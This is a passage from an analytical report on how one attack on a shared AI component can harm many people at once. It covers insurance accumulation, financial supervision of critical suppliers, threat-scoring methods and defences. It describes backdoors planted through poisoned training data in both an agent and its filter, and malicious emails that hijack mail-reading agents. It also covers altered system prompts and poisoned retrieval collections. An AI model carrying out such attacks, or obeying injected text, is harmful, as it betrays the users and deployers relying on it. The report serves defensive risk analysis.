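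If an agent and its filter share a base model, poisoned documents in that model's training data could plant a backdoor in both. Buying the filter from another company doesn't rule this out, since that company may have trained on the same web pages, and models from different developers can make similar errors anyway. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends layers that differ at least partly in what they observe, which models they use and what authority they have. For an agent that handles payments, one such layer could be a fixed rule in the bank's software that holds any transfer above $500 for approval. The rule would not take the agent's conversation as input, so text that causes both the agent and its filter to fail would not affect it.

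### Attackers look for the shared cause

Searching for shared causes helps against attacks as well as accidents, but the measured failure rates apply only to accidents, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. For example, the two programs failed together on 325 of a million random cases, so someone sending random inputs would need about 3,000 attempts, on average, to make both fail. That would take about three hours at 1,000 attempts an hour. But anyone who knew about a shared mistake in the geometry could construct an input that made both fail every time.

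Attackers may not need a shared weakness. They can write one email with a passage that misleads the model and another that misleads the filter, so it can get past both layers even if their accidental failures are completely independent. This may partly explain a finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate even though developers have made them more robust.

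Old failure records are also less useful for AI than for reactors. A valve design may stay in service for decades, while a provider may replace its model several times a year, and the weaknesses the model shares with the filter can change each time.

A more informative test is to have skilled testers attack the model and filter together, then compare how long they take to defeat both with how long they take to defeat each one alone. If they defeat both almost as quickly as the model alone, the filter adds little protection against a deliberate attack, however well it catches ordinary mistakes. If the testers fail, the provider learns less, because someone with more time or a better idea might still succeed.

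## How do insurers and financial supervisors treat losses that arrive together?

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for up to $1 million each, and 1% of them lose $500,000 in a typical year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer expects 100 claims totalling $50 million a year, and in 99 years out of 100 it pays no more than about $62 million. It could probably survive a single $100 million claim from one unusually large client. But if 4,000 of the businesses rely on the same AI provider, and a break-in there costs each of them $500,000, the insurer owes $2 billion, or 40 times its usual yearly payments.

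Insurers call it accumulation when one event produces claims on many policies. Selling more policies doesn't average out this risk, because the same event can affect the new policies too. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who says that insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one client but cannot easily price a mistake by an AI provider that hits many clients together.

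### How an insurer models accumulation

Insurers have modelled failures at cloud companies for years. The work goes roughly like this:

1. They map which clients depend on which suppliers.
2. They write scenarios, each stating what fails, for how long, and which clients it affects.
3. They estimate what each affected client would lose and how much of that its policy would cover.
4. They add up the claims and give each scenario a probability. This produces figures such as the yearly loss they expect to exceed only once in 200 years.
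5. They compare that loss with the money they have. If it is too large, they lower their limits, exclude some losses, or buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers.

In one possible scenario, the AI provider shared by the 4,000 businesses is down for 18 hours, and 1,000 of them have a working backup. If the other 3,000 each lose $10,000 an hour, their total loss is 3,000 × 18 × $10,000 = $540 million. Cyber policies typically cover business interruption only after a waiting period of eight to 12 hours. With a ten-hour wait, the insurer would cover the last eight hours, which cost $240 million. It could reduce this amount by capping payments for supplier outages at $50,000 per client or by excluding such outages.

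| Policy terms | Insurer pays | Clients bear |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-hour wait only | $240 million | $300 million |
| Wait and a $50,000 cap | $150 million | $390 million |
| Supplier outages excluded | Nothing | $540 million |

The total loss is $540 million in every row. Limits and exclusions protect the insurer, but they reduce the harm only if they lead clients to arrange backups.

The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the modelling company CyberCube did a study of this kind on the US cyber insurance market in 2019. Carrier Management (2019) reports that they ran 23 catastrophe scenarios, with estimated frequencies and severities, on a hypothetical portfolio of $2.6 billion, presumably in yearly premiums. According to Insurance Journal (2019), a long outage at a major cloud company would cost insurers $14.3 billion, and widespread theft from a large email provider would cost about $19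 billion. If the $2.6 billion is yearly premiums, the cloud outage would cost more than five years of them. Business interruption made up 92% of the outage's cost, so the estimate depends heavily on how long clients stay offline.

### A published scenario: an attack on the payments system

Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system. The attack hits several financial organisations at once and disrupts business worldwide. They estimated the economic output lost over five years in three versions of the scenario. Lloyd's left the loss for the middle version out of its announcement, but the other figures imply about $9 trillion.

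| Version | Probability | Global loss over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | About $9 trillion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion |

The probability-weighted average loss is $3.5 trillion. The three probabilities add up to 3.94%, so the expected loss is 0.0394 × $3.5 trillion, or about $140 billion.

Lloyd's describes these probabilities in two conflicting ways. It calls them chances over the next five years, but it also calls the major version a 1-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16% chance of happening in any five years. If the percentages are yearly, the expected five-year loss is closer to $700 billion.

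The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* quotes an acknowledgement that attacks of this kind "have never been seen", so the probabilities rest on judgement. The comparison with the insurance market is more robust. Even a loss a hundred times smaller than the model's average would be almost four times the just over $9 billion in premiums that cyber insurers worldwide had collected the year before. Most of the loss would fall on people and businesses not insured against it.

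### Exclusions and new cover for AI

Many existing policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so they may cover AI losses that the insurer never priced. Insurers call this silent cover. They had the same problem with cyberattacks until Lloyd's began requiring property policies to state whether they covered cyber losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and so benefits if businesses worry about gaps in their other policies.

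In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, described in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes harms such as defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to claims about a company's products and finished work. The insurer Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to almost any use or development of AI.

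In July 2026, someone who helped write the ISO exclusions didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would charge extra to cover AI risks instead of excluding them. No leading court case had yet shown how judges would read the exclusions.

How an exclusion applies to an attack depends on the harm. If someone altered an assistant's medical advice and users were injured, the general liability policy of a business that offered the assistant might no longer cover their claims. A theft of customer records would more likely fall under the business's cyber policy, which the ISO forms don't change. Leung and colleagues point out that a token theft like the one at Drift could count as a cyber event, a failure of an AI agent and an excluded liability claim all at once.

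Insurers have also started selling cover specifically for AI. Armilla launched a liability policy in April 2025 and had raised its limit to $25 million by January 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million, and a Munich Re subsidiary began covering small businesses in March 2026.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which makes 1,430 combinations. Insurers had taken a visible position on only 461. They claimed to cover the threat in 53% of those, excluded it in 20%, and left cover unclear in the rest. The 53% is an upper limit, because the researchers accepted marketing descriptions as evidence of cover. They found no product that covers the accumulated losses of many clients after one model provider fails.

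Some specialists doubt that such losses would be very large at present. Guy Carpenter's *Assessing the Current Landscape in AI Risk Quantification* (2026) argues that companies mostly use AI to work more efficiently or stand out from competitors, so an interruption wouldn't necessarily produce a major accumulation of losses. This is plausible for a one-day outage of a marketing department's AI assistant. The argument is weaker for attacks that steal data or misdirect agents while the service keeps running. In April 2026 CyberCube warned that insurers would need to model shared AI providers explicitly if AI became core infrastructure, according to Artemis.

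### Is a fault at a model provider like a hurricane?

Insurers already cover hurricanes, which also produce thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues argue that a fault at a model provider differs from a hurricane because it has no outside trigger and no obvious measure of severity comparable to wind speed. A faulty model update affects every client that uses the model.

The argument about triggers is weak. An attacker who breaks into a provider comes from outside, as a storm does, and a power cut, one of the paper's own examples of an ordinary correlated loss, can start with an operator's mistake. The lack of a scale for severity is a more serious problem. An insurer can use wind speed to estimate the damage to a street of similar houses, but it can't tell from an hour of altered answers whether a client lost nothing or its whole customer database. Storms also stay within a region,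 so an insurer can balance clients in Florida against clients in Japan, but clients in both places may use the same model.

The paper tests the risk against six conditions for insurability and finds two the hardest to meet. The losses are not independent, and clients would not pay a premium large enough to cover them all at once. The premium can be smaller than the largest possible loss, but the insurer needs access to enough money to cover that loss, and its investors want a return for providing it.

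Take the 4,000 clients again, and suppose each has a 1-in-200 chance of losing $500,000 in a year. The expected loss is $2,500 per client. If the losses are independent, a once-in-200-years total is about 32 claims, or $16 million. If they all come from one event, it is $2 billion. Suppose investors want 8% a year on the money set aside:

premium per client = $2,500 + (8% × money set aside) ÷ 4,000

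This gives a premium of about $2,800 for independent losses and $42,500 for the shared event. Few businesses would pay $42,500 to insure against a 1-in-200 chance of losing $500,000. The real gap would be smaller, because an insurer can hold the same money against both the shared event and other disasters, such as hurricanes, that are unlikely to happen in the same year.

Leung and colleagues compare six ways to handle losses that arrive together. They expect contracts with providers and using several suppliers to come first, because businesses can arrange these themselves. Insurers owned by their members might follow, then shared reinsurance pools and catastrophe bonds, with a government guarantee last. Catastrophe bonds pay the insurer, at the investors' expense, when a specified event occurs. Nobody has agreed on a suitable event for AI. For example, a bond that paid after a 12-hour outage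 would pay nothing if an attacker altered the system prompt and left the service running.

### Three sources of accumulation, and the case for backups

Trout and colleagues divide accumulation from AI agents into three kinds:

- A single point of failure is a supplier or tool that many businesses depend on, such as a model provider or a cloud company.
- Correlation means that separate deployments suffer from the same outside trigger, such as a court ruling or a jailbreak that works on every model.
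- Systemic risk comes from agents interacting, as when one agent's behaviour changes that of others and the effect feeds back.

These roughly match altering a shared component, reusing one attack against separate targets, and spreading from unit to unit. The match is not exact because Trout and colleagues classify prompt injections that copy themselves between agents as correlation, even though they are a form of spread.

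Trout and colleagues think the damage from a failure at one model provider is limited because providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most application developers keep a "hot backup", a second provider ready to take over immediately. They cite no evidence for how common these backups are.

A backup provider is most useful in an outage, when everyone can see that the first provider has stopped working. Even then, it may be overloaded if everyone switches to it at once. If provider A handles 50% of the traffic, B 30% and C 20%, moving all of A's customers to B raises B's share to 80%, almost three times its normal load. Trout and colleagues recommend systems that would spread the diverted traffic across several providers.

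A backup provider helps much less against an attack that leaves the service running. A business won't switch providers because of a bad answer that looks normal, and the second model may give the same bad answer, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Switching also can't recover stolen data. Keeping customer data and live access tokens at two providers gives thieves a second place to steal them. If each provider has an independent 1% chance of a break-in each year, using two instead of one raises the yearly chance of at least one break-in from 1% to about 2%.

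For now, insurers mostly manage accumulation by excluding large failures at model providers and keeping coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues call these methods "blunt (but effective)", which is fair from an insurer's point of view. They add that insurers can't enforce the exclusion without records showing whether the model provider caused the loss. An AI provider needs much the same records to find the users who received a bad version.

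### How supervisors deal with shared suppliers

Financial supervisors can't exclude a risk from the banking system, so they try to find out which suppliers the system depends on and make those suppliers more resilient.

The simplest measure is the share of firms that use the same supplier. A Bank of England survey published in 2020 found that two companies supplied about 70% of the banks and 80% of the insurers that ran their infrastructure in the cloud, according to Claims Journal's *Tech Giants Face More BOE Scrutiny Under Supplier Risk Rules* (2024). This kind of figure can mislead because it counts small and large banks equally. If seven of ten banks use one supplier but together handle only 10% of payments, that supplier matters less than one serving a single bank that handles half of all payments.

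The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Besides the number of customers, it considers criticality, or how much a firm depends on the service, and substitutability, or how easily the firm could replace the supplier (Financial Stability Board, 2025). But an FSB report from October 2025 says that dependence on outside suppliers is particularly hard to monitor because data are limited and suppliers are not transparent. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes its verdict that regulators were still at an "early stage" in tracking AI risks.

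#### Designating critical suppliers

In November 2025 the European Union designated 19 technology companies as critical to finance, which brings them under direct oversight. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The UK designated four companies on 13 July 2026: Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. British and European regulators have agreed to share information about such suppliers.

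Companies designated as critical third parties in the UK must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Banks are still responsible for checking their own suppliers and making contingency plans.

The UK list doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The government can add any number of companies at any time. Even for a designated company, oversight covers only its services to the financial sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology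 providers*. Under this regime, regulators could examine how an AI service supports banks but not how the same service is used in hospitals.

#### Testing firms together

UK regulators can require designated suppliers to test how they would cope with severe scenarios, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Testing a supplier and its customers together can reveal problems that separate tests miss. Suppose three banks each send a million payments an hour through one provider and plan to switch to the same backup, which can handle 1.5 million an hour. Each bank passes a test on its own, but if the provider fails, the backup can handle only half of their combined payments.

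#### What supervisors said about AI in 2026

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) consulted on 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. Orrick (2026) lists supply-chain concentration and business continuity among the subjects they cover. The FSB presented the practices as recommendations and did not create new international standards.

In August, Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers that the most immediate concern about the most advanced AI models was their effect on cyber risk. He urged financial firms to strengthen their ability to recover from attacks, and asked that the critical technology suppliers they share be resilient (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

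The Bank of England's November warnings covered other ways losses could arrive together. Its Financial Policy Committee warned that markets could become more volatile if many AI agents reacted to similar information or to one another, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This could happen even if every agent worked as intended and no supplier failed. The Bank also warned that the debts and financial links behind AI companies could spread losses between investors without any technical fault.

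According to Head Topics' *Bank of England*, a summary of a German newspaper report, an expert panel at the Bank warned that many organisations rely on relatively few AI suppliers, and that replacing a supplier will probably not get easier as quickly as AI use grows. The panel, which includes staff from Amazon and Microsoft, mainly asked for more transparency.

### What an AI provider could use

An AI provider is better placed than an insurer to map who depends on what, because its billing and usage records show which customers use each model. For its threat model, it could ask its largest customers what they use the service for and what they would lose in an hour of downtime, a day of altered answers, or a leak. It would still miss its customers' customers. If a software company sells an assistant to 300 hospitals, the provider may see only one account.

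The provider can't yet use insurance claims to estimate how likely or costly an attack would be. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any of the new AI insurance products. Armilla and AIUC had been selling theirs for less than two years, while Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018 but doesn't publish its losses. Public incident reports are not a substitute, because they rarely show what an insurer would have paid, but they suggest that the available cover is a poor guide to which problems are common. In a follow-up study of 3,054 incidents, Leung and colleagues found none caused by model drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, although seven products claimed to cover it. Three products claimed to cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

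Insured losses also leave out much of the harm to people. If an attacker published the private conversations of ten million users, many might suffer badly but be unable to win a claim in court. Trout and colleagues say insurers have no interest in harms too diffuse to bring to court. This is another reason to count the people affected separately from the money lost.

The greatest gap is the lack of public information about who depends on which model. Trout and colleagues say that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, but they also say that nobody systematically tracks the share of agents relying on those three. Market share isn't a good measure of dependence, because a company may spend heavily on a model it could quickly replace and very little on one that approves all its payments.

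Publishing a full list of customers and what they use each model for would also help attackers choose targets. A provider could instead publish totals, such as the number of banks and hospitals that use each model for essential work, and give the details to a regulator in confidence. UK regulators can already demand information from designated suppliers, but only about services to the financial sector, so this power would not show them which hospitals rely on each model.

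## Do existing AI security methods and rules count the people affected?

An AI provider knows roughly how many people use its service, but the usual methods for finding and ranking threats make little use of that number. DREAD, which Microsoft devised and later dropped, is the only common method that scores affected users, and it measures them as a percentage. Some laws use absolute numbers. EU law counts the users of large platforms, and California's AI law counts the people killed or seriously injured in a single incident.

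### Methods that sort threats

STRIDE, also from Microsoft, is a list of six types of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. An analyst goes through a diagram of the system and considers which types could occur at each part. For an assistant's system prompt, the analyst would list tampering as one threat. That entry would be the same whether the assistant had ten users or ten million, because STRIDE covers how an attack works, and analysts need other methods to assess its size.

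MITRE ATLAS, run by the US non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. An analyst can use it to look up how attackers have poisoned training data, but not how many users the same technique would reach in their own service.

MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers, including models, data flows, infrastructure and outside services. Checking each layer in turn makes it harder to overlook a part and would reveal many shared components, but the analyst would still have to find out who relies on each one.

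Classifying an attack can also hide its size by splitting it across categories. In the power grid example from Thapa and colleagues, an altered document leads an operator to take an unsafe action. They point out that a list of attack types would split this event among prompt injection, data poisoning, supply-chain compromise and operator deception. A list of development stages would split it differently. Their alternative keeps the event together by adding a separate category for how failures spread between systems, but it still doesn't count the people affected.

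### DREAD: affected users as a percentage

DREAD gives a threat up to ten points each for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then adds them up. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) describes a version that gives a threat 6 points if it affects few users, 8 if it affects administrators and 10 if it affects all users. In-Portal's *Threat Classification* quotes Microsoft as asking for the number of affected users "as a rough percentage".

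A flaw that affects all ten users of a small service therefore gets 10 points, the same as a flaw that affects all ten million users of a large service. If a flaw affects one million of the ten million, an analyst might reasonably call 10% "few" and give it 6 points. The small service's flaw would then score higher, although it affects ten people rather than one million.

According to EC-Council's *What Is the DREAD Model?*, Microsoft abandoned DREAD over concerns that its scores were subjective, but some large companies and the military still use it. Microsoft replaced DREAD with STRIDE.

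### CVSS: two useful fields that don't change the score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a widely used standard for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. Analysts rate how easy a flaw is to exploit and how badly it could damage the vulnerable system and any others connected to it. Version 4, released in November 2023, added several supplemental fields, and two of them are relevant to reach:

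- "Automatable" records whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, from finding targets to exploiting them. SecurityWeek explains it as "wormable".
- "Value density" records how much an attacker gains from one successful attack. CERT/CC's *Value Density (CVSS)* gives two values, "diffuse" for systems with limited resources and "concentrated" for systems rich in them, which professional operators usually run.

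Together, these fields can distinguish some of the ways an attack reaches many people. An email that works against one Copilot mailbox after another would be rated automatable, but also diffuse because each success exposes one person's data. The system that publishes an assistant's standing instructions would be rated concentrated.

However, FIRST's official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, says that supplemental fields do not modify the final score. A team that ranks vulnerabilities by score would get the same ranking with or without them. The fields are also coarse, since "concentrated" could describe both a mail server with 200 users and an assistant with 700 million.

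CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the same two fields in a method called SSVC. The fields can affect what a team does, because an analyst follows a decision tree to an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately, instead of calculating a score.

### OWASP's lists and its score for agents

OWASP, a security non-profit, maintains two top-ten lists for AI. OWASP (2025) covers agents, and OWASP (2026) covers applications built on language models. Both rank kinds of risk to help teams decide where to look first. Prompt injection again came first in the 2026 list despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). A risk's rank is therefore not a guide to how many people it has harmed.

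OWASP has also developed a scoring system for agents, AIVSS. It starts with a flaw's CVSS score, called the base, and adds to it according to ten features of the agent. These include whether it acts without human approval, keeps long-term memory or works with other agents. Each feature gets 0, 0.5 or 1:

score = [base + (10 − base) × (sum of features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

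The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor falls from 1 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong protection.

OWASP says these features expand a flaw's "blast radius", but none measures how many users a flaw affects. The closest is dynamic identity, which gets the highest score if an agent can take on different roles or cross from one customer's part of the system to another's.

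### One flaw with ten users and with ten million

One of OWASP's examples involves a shared component. A disgruntled employee poisons the document collection that a company's public relations agent searches, and the agent leaks internal data. The base score is 5.8 and the features add up to 7.5, so with the default values for the other terms the result is:

5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 8.86, which rounds to 8.9

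Suppose the agent is a customer assistant that leaks a little information about each user whose question retrieves the poisoned text. The table keeps OWASP's ratings and adds plausible DREAD scores.

| | All of 10 users | All of 10 million users | 1 million of 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reproducibility | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Exploitability | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Affected users | 10 | 10 | 6 |
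| Discoverability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DREAD total, out of 50 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| OWASP agent score, out of 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

Going from ten users to ten million changes neither score. The agent score might rise if the larger service also had a more complex design. For example, if it used many cooperating agents, the value for that feature would go from 0.5 to 1 and the agent score from 8.9 to 9.1, which moves the flaw from "high" to "critical". But a ten-user service with the same design would also get 9.1.

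Reducing the number of people affected also has a limited effect on the score. If the provider tried changes to the document collection on 1% of users first, a leak caught at that stage would reach 100,000 people instead of ten million. OWASP's largest allowance for protection would lower the score by a third, to 5.9, whether the provider limited the leak to 100,000 people or to one.

OWASP recommends reassessing an agent when its design or the threats against it change, and at scheduled reviews. It doesn't mention growth in the number of users. A service could go from ten users to ten million without triggering a reassessment, and the next scheduled review would produce the same score unless something else had changed.

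It is better to write the number of users next to the score than to multiply the two. OWASP warns that a rise in score from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as a rise from 9 to 10, so the product would have no clear meaning.

### Should a vulnerability score include scale?

There is a good case for leaving the number of users out of a flaw's published score. A flaw in an open-source library may affect a company with ten users and another with ten million, and whoever publishes the score usually doesn't know who has installed the library. The number of users also changes daily, while the faulty code stays the same. If the score reflected the largest deployment, small companies would rush to fix flaws that threatened few people.

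This means someone else must later account for the number of people affected. CVSS lets each organisation adjust a score to its own circumstances, for instance by rating how important confidentiality is to it. But the default already assumes the highest importance, so a company with ten million users can't use that rating to raise the score. No single company can see the total number of people at risk, either. If 4,000 companies with 500 customers each install the same faulty library, two million people are at risk, but each company may record only its own 500.

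The case for leaving the number of people affected out of a score is much weaker for an AI service that one provider runs, because the provider knows how many people use it and is the only one that needs the score. The case doesn't hold for OWASP's agent score either, because that score already depends on how a company has deployed the agent. When deployment features account for most of the score, OWASP advises limiting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy instead of concentrating on the flaw.

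### Guidance from Microsoft, the Frontier Model Forum and NIST

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* says that multiplying impact by likelihood doesn't work for very large systems, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day. With three billion interactions a day, it would indeed occur about 3,000 times. But the error comes from using the likelihood for one interaction, and multiplying by the number of interactions corrects it.

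Microsoft is describing 3,000 separate failures, each affecting one conversation, and its advice is less suitable for a single failure that affects everyone. It recommends prioritizing severe risks however rare they are, which would help with an attack on a shared component if "severe" included the number of victims. But it also suggests that companies may handle rare, severe failures through manual escalation and human review. If an altered system prompt harmed a million people on the same day, reviewing every case would take 20,000 person-days at 50 cases per reviewer per day.

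The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, does not count the people affected by an agent's failure. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) says the potential damage grows with the trust and permissions the user has granted the agent. It recommends limiting what each agent can do. For riskier uses, it discusses a proposal that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

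That would have helped against the malicious email to Copilot, which depended on all three. But it measures the danger one user at a time. Suppose ten million people let an agent read their calendars and nothing else. Each takes a small risk, but a compromised calendar tool could expose all ten million calendars. The Forum recognises the danger of compromised tools and describes directories of vetted ones as a defence. It also divides responsibility for security among developers, deployers, toolmakers, outside services and users, but gives none of them the job of counting how many people depend on a tool.

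NIST, the US standards institute, has requested information on agent security, and the Forum's brief cites a response that Anthropic submitted in March 2026. According to the Forum, NIST's existing security frameworks are still useful for the infrastructure agents run on, but its main cybersecurity framework, first released in 2014, was not designed for current agents. In its separate AI risk framework, published in 2023, NIST asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact. They can include the number of people affected in the magnitude, but they don't have to.

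### The EU: reach, but mainly for the most advanced models

The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Hacker and colleagues break the definition into three parts. The risk must have a significant impact, which can result from the model's reach. It must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning into the products and services that others build on the model.

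An attack on a popular assistant's system prompt could meet the first condition, and the third if other companies' products used the same instructions. It may not meet the second, which requires the risk to be specific to advanced capabilities, because an instruction that sends people to a fraudulent payment page might work just as well on an older model. Hacker and colleagues criticise this condition because less advanced models can also cause widespread harm.

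The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a measure unrelated to how many people use it. However, when the European Commission decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, it can also consider how many people and businesses have registered to use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

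The 2025 Code of Practice explains how providers can meet these duties. It lists a risk's dependence on reach, along with its speed and difficulty of reversal, among the characteristics that can contribute to systemic risk. However, the four risks it specifically names are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. An attack that altered an assistant to manipulate its users might count as harmful manipulation. Stealing a connector's stored tokens fits none of the four well, though providers must also look for other systemic risks.

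The Code calls for providers to protect their models against unauthorised access, release and theft, including by insiders. This helps most against someone who wants to steal or replace the weights, and is less clearly aimed at the packages and connectors around the model.

The Code also sets deadlines for initial reports of serious incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The number of victims doesn't change the deadline, so a provider has ten days to report one death or a thousand. The number could still appear in the report, which should describe the harm and the victim or group affected.

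The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, has a much simpler test. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can check that number, and Hacker and colleagues think this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. But the test counts everyone who uses a service, even if an attack could reach only a few of them.

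### US states: 50 or 100 people in one incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a "catastrophic risk" partly by the number of people harmed. The term covers risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish how they assess and reduce these risks. The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act, the state's AI law, set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion.

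Like an F–N curve, the California definition depends on the number of people harmed in one event, but it would miss many attacks on shared components. If an altered assistant cheated ten million users out of $90 each, the total loss of $900 million would be below the threshold. Publishing those users' private conversations might cause no deaths, injuries or property loss.

The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. If an intruder had written the fraudulent instruction, lawyers could argue over whether the model acted without such oversight.

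The law sets a lower reporting threshold for tampering with a model's weights, which a developer must report if it results in even one death or injury. An edit to the system prompt could cause the same harm, but that rule would not cover it because the edit leaves the weights unchanged.

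## Which defences limit how many people are affected?

A provider that knows how many people an attack could reach still has to bring the number down. It can make a compromise less likely, expose fewer users to it, slow it down, or make the harm easier to undo. For one attack on a shared component, the four combine roughly like this:

people left with lasting harm per year = chance of compromise × people exposed × share reached before someone stops it × share whose harm nobody can undo

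If the yearly chance of compromise is 1%, a million people are exposed, 20% of them are reached and half of those reached suffer lasting harm, the average is 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1,000 people with lasting harm a year. Halving any one of the four factors cuts this to 500. But if the provider halves only the chance of compromise, a successful attack still leaves 100,000 people with lasting harm. Halving any other factor cuts that to 50,000.

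| Defence | What it mainly changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Chance of compromise | Slower changes, including urgent ones |
| Signed releases | Chance of compromise | A key to guard, and no updates if it is lost |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | People exposed | More permission requests and interrupted tasks |
| Separation between customers | People exposed | Duplicate systems to run and patch |
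| Several different models | People exposed | Separate testing and maintenance for each |
| Staged rollout | Speed | Later delivery of urgent fixes |
| Limits on a fleet's total actions | Speed | Delays to legitimate work on busy days |
| Emergency stop | Speed | Half-finished tasks and lost service |
| Rehearsed recovery | Ability to undo harm | Staff time and spare systems |

### Guarding shared instructions and software

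xAI had a review process for changes to Grok's system prompt, and somebody bypassed it. That is harder to do if the publishing system itself rejects any change without a second person's approval. If 40 employees can edit the prompt alone, an attacker needs only one of their passwords. With the rule, the attacker needs two, or one password and a colleague who approves without reading closely. Careless approval becomes more likely as the number of changes grows, because a reviewer who sees 50 a day and has never found a bad one will probably stop looking hard. The rule also has to cover the creation of accounts, or an administrator could invent the second person.

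Signed releases protect software after it leaves the publisher. The publisher uses a secret key to produce a signature for the finished file, and each computer checks the signature before installing. Someone who breaks into the download server can replace the file but can't sign the replacement. In the Cline attack, a stolen publishing token was enough to release a version under the company's name. If users' computers had also required a signature from a key stored elsewhere, the attacker would have needed that key too. Signatures don't help when the attacker gets into the release process, as the worm with valid attestations showed.

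Some controls make each agent harder to hijack. The Frontier Model Forum describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into restricted code and tracks where every piece of data came from. A separate program runs the code and enforces the security rules, so text in an email can't silently change what the agent does. This could stop one malicious email from hijacking the agents that read it in fifty thousand mailboxes. However, all of those agents would then depend on that program, and a mistake in its rules would affect every one of them.

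### Narrow credentials and separate customers

An agent that reads a user's mail for ten minutes a day only needs a token that works for those ten minutes. Suppose a connector serves a million such users, with their ten-minute periods spread evenly across the day. A thief who copied all the stored tokens at one moment would find about 1,000,000 × 10 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 6,900 that still worked, instead of a million. But an intruder who stayed for a whole day could collect every user's token as the connector used it, and might also find the longer-lasting credential that the connector uses to request new tokens.

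Users can already restrict some agents to particular tools for each task, or let them see sensitive information only once. The Frontier Model Forum points out that agents are especially useful for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox. If permission expires after each job, the user has to renew it every day. If the system renews it automatically, the agent has nearly permanent access again. Asking people to confirm risky actions can also fail, because some people will approve the requests without reading them.

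A provider can divide its customers into groups, each with its own keys, data stores and copy of the service. A break-in at one group then doesn't affect the others, as long as no shared administrator account gives access to them all. The provider pays for spare capacity in every group and has to patch each copy. If it forgets one, the customers in that group are less safe than they would have been on a single well-maintained system.

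### Does it help to use several models?

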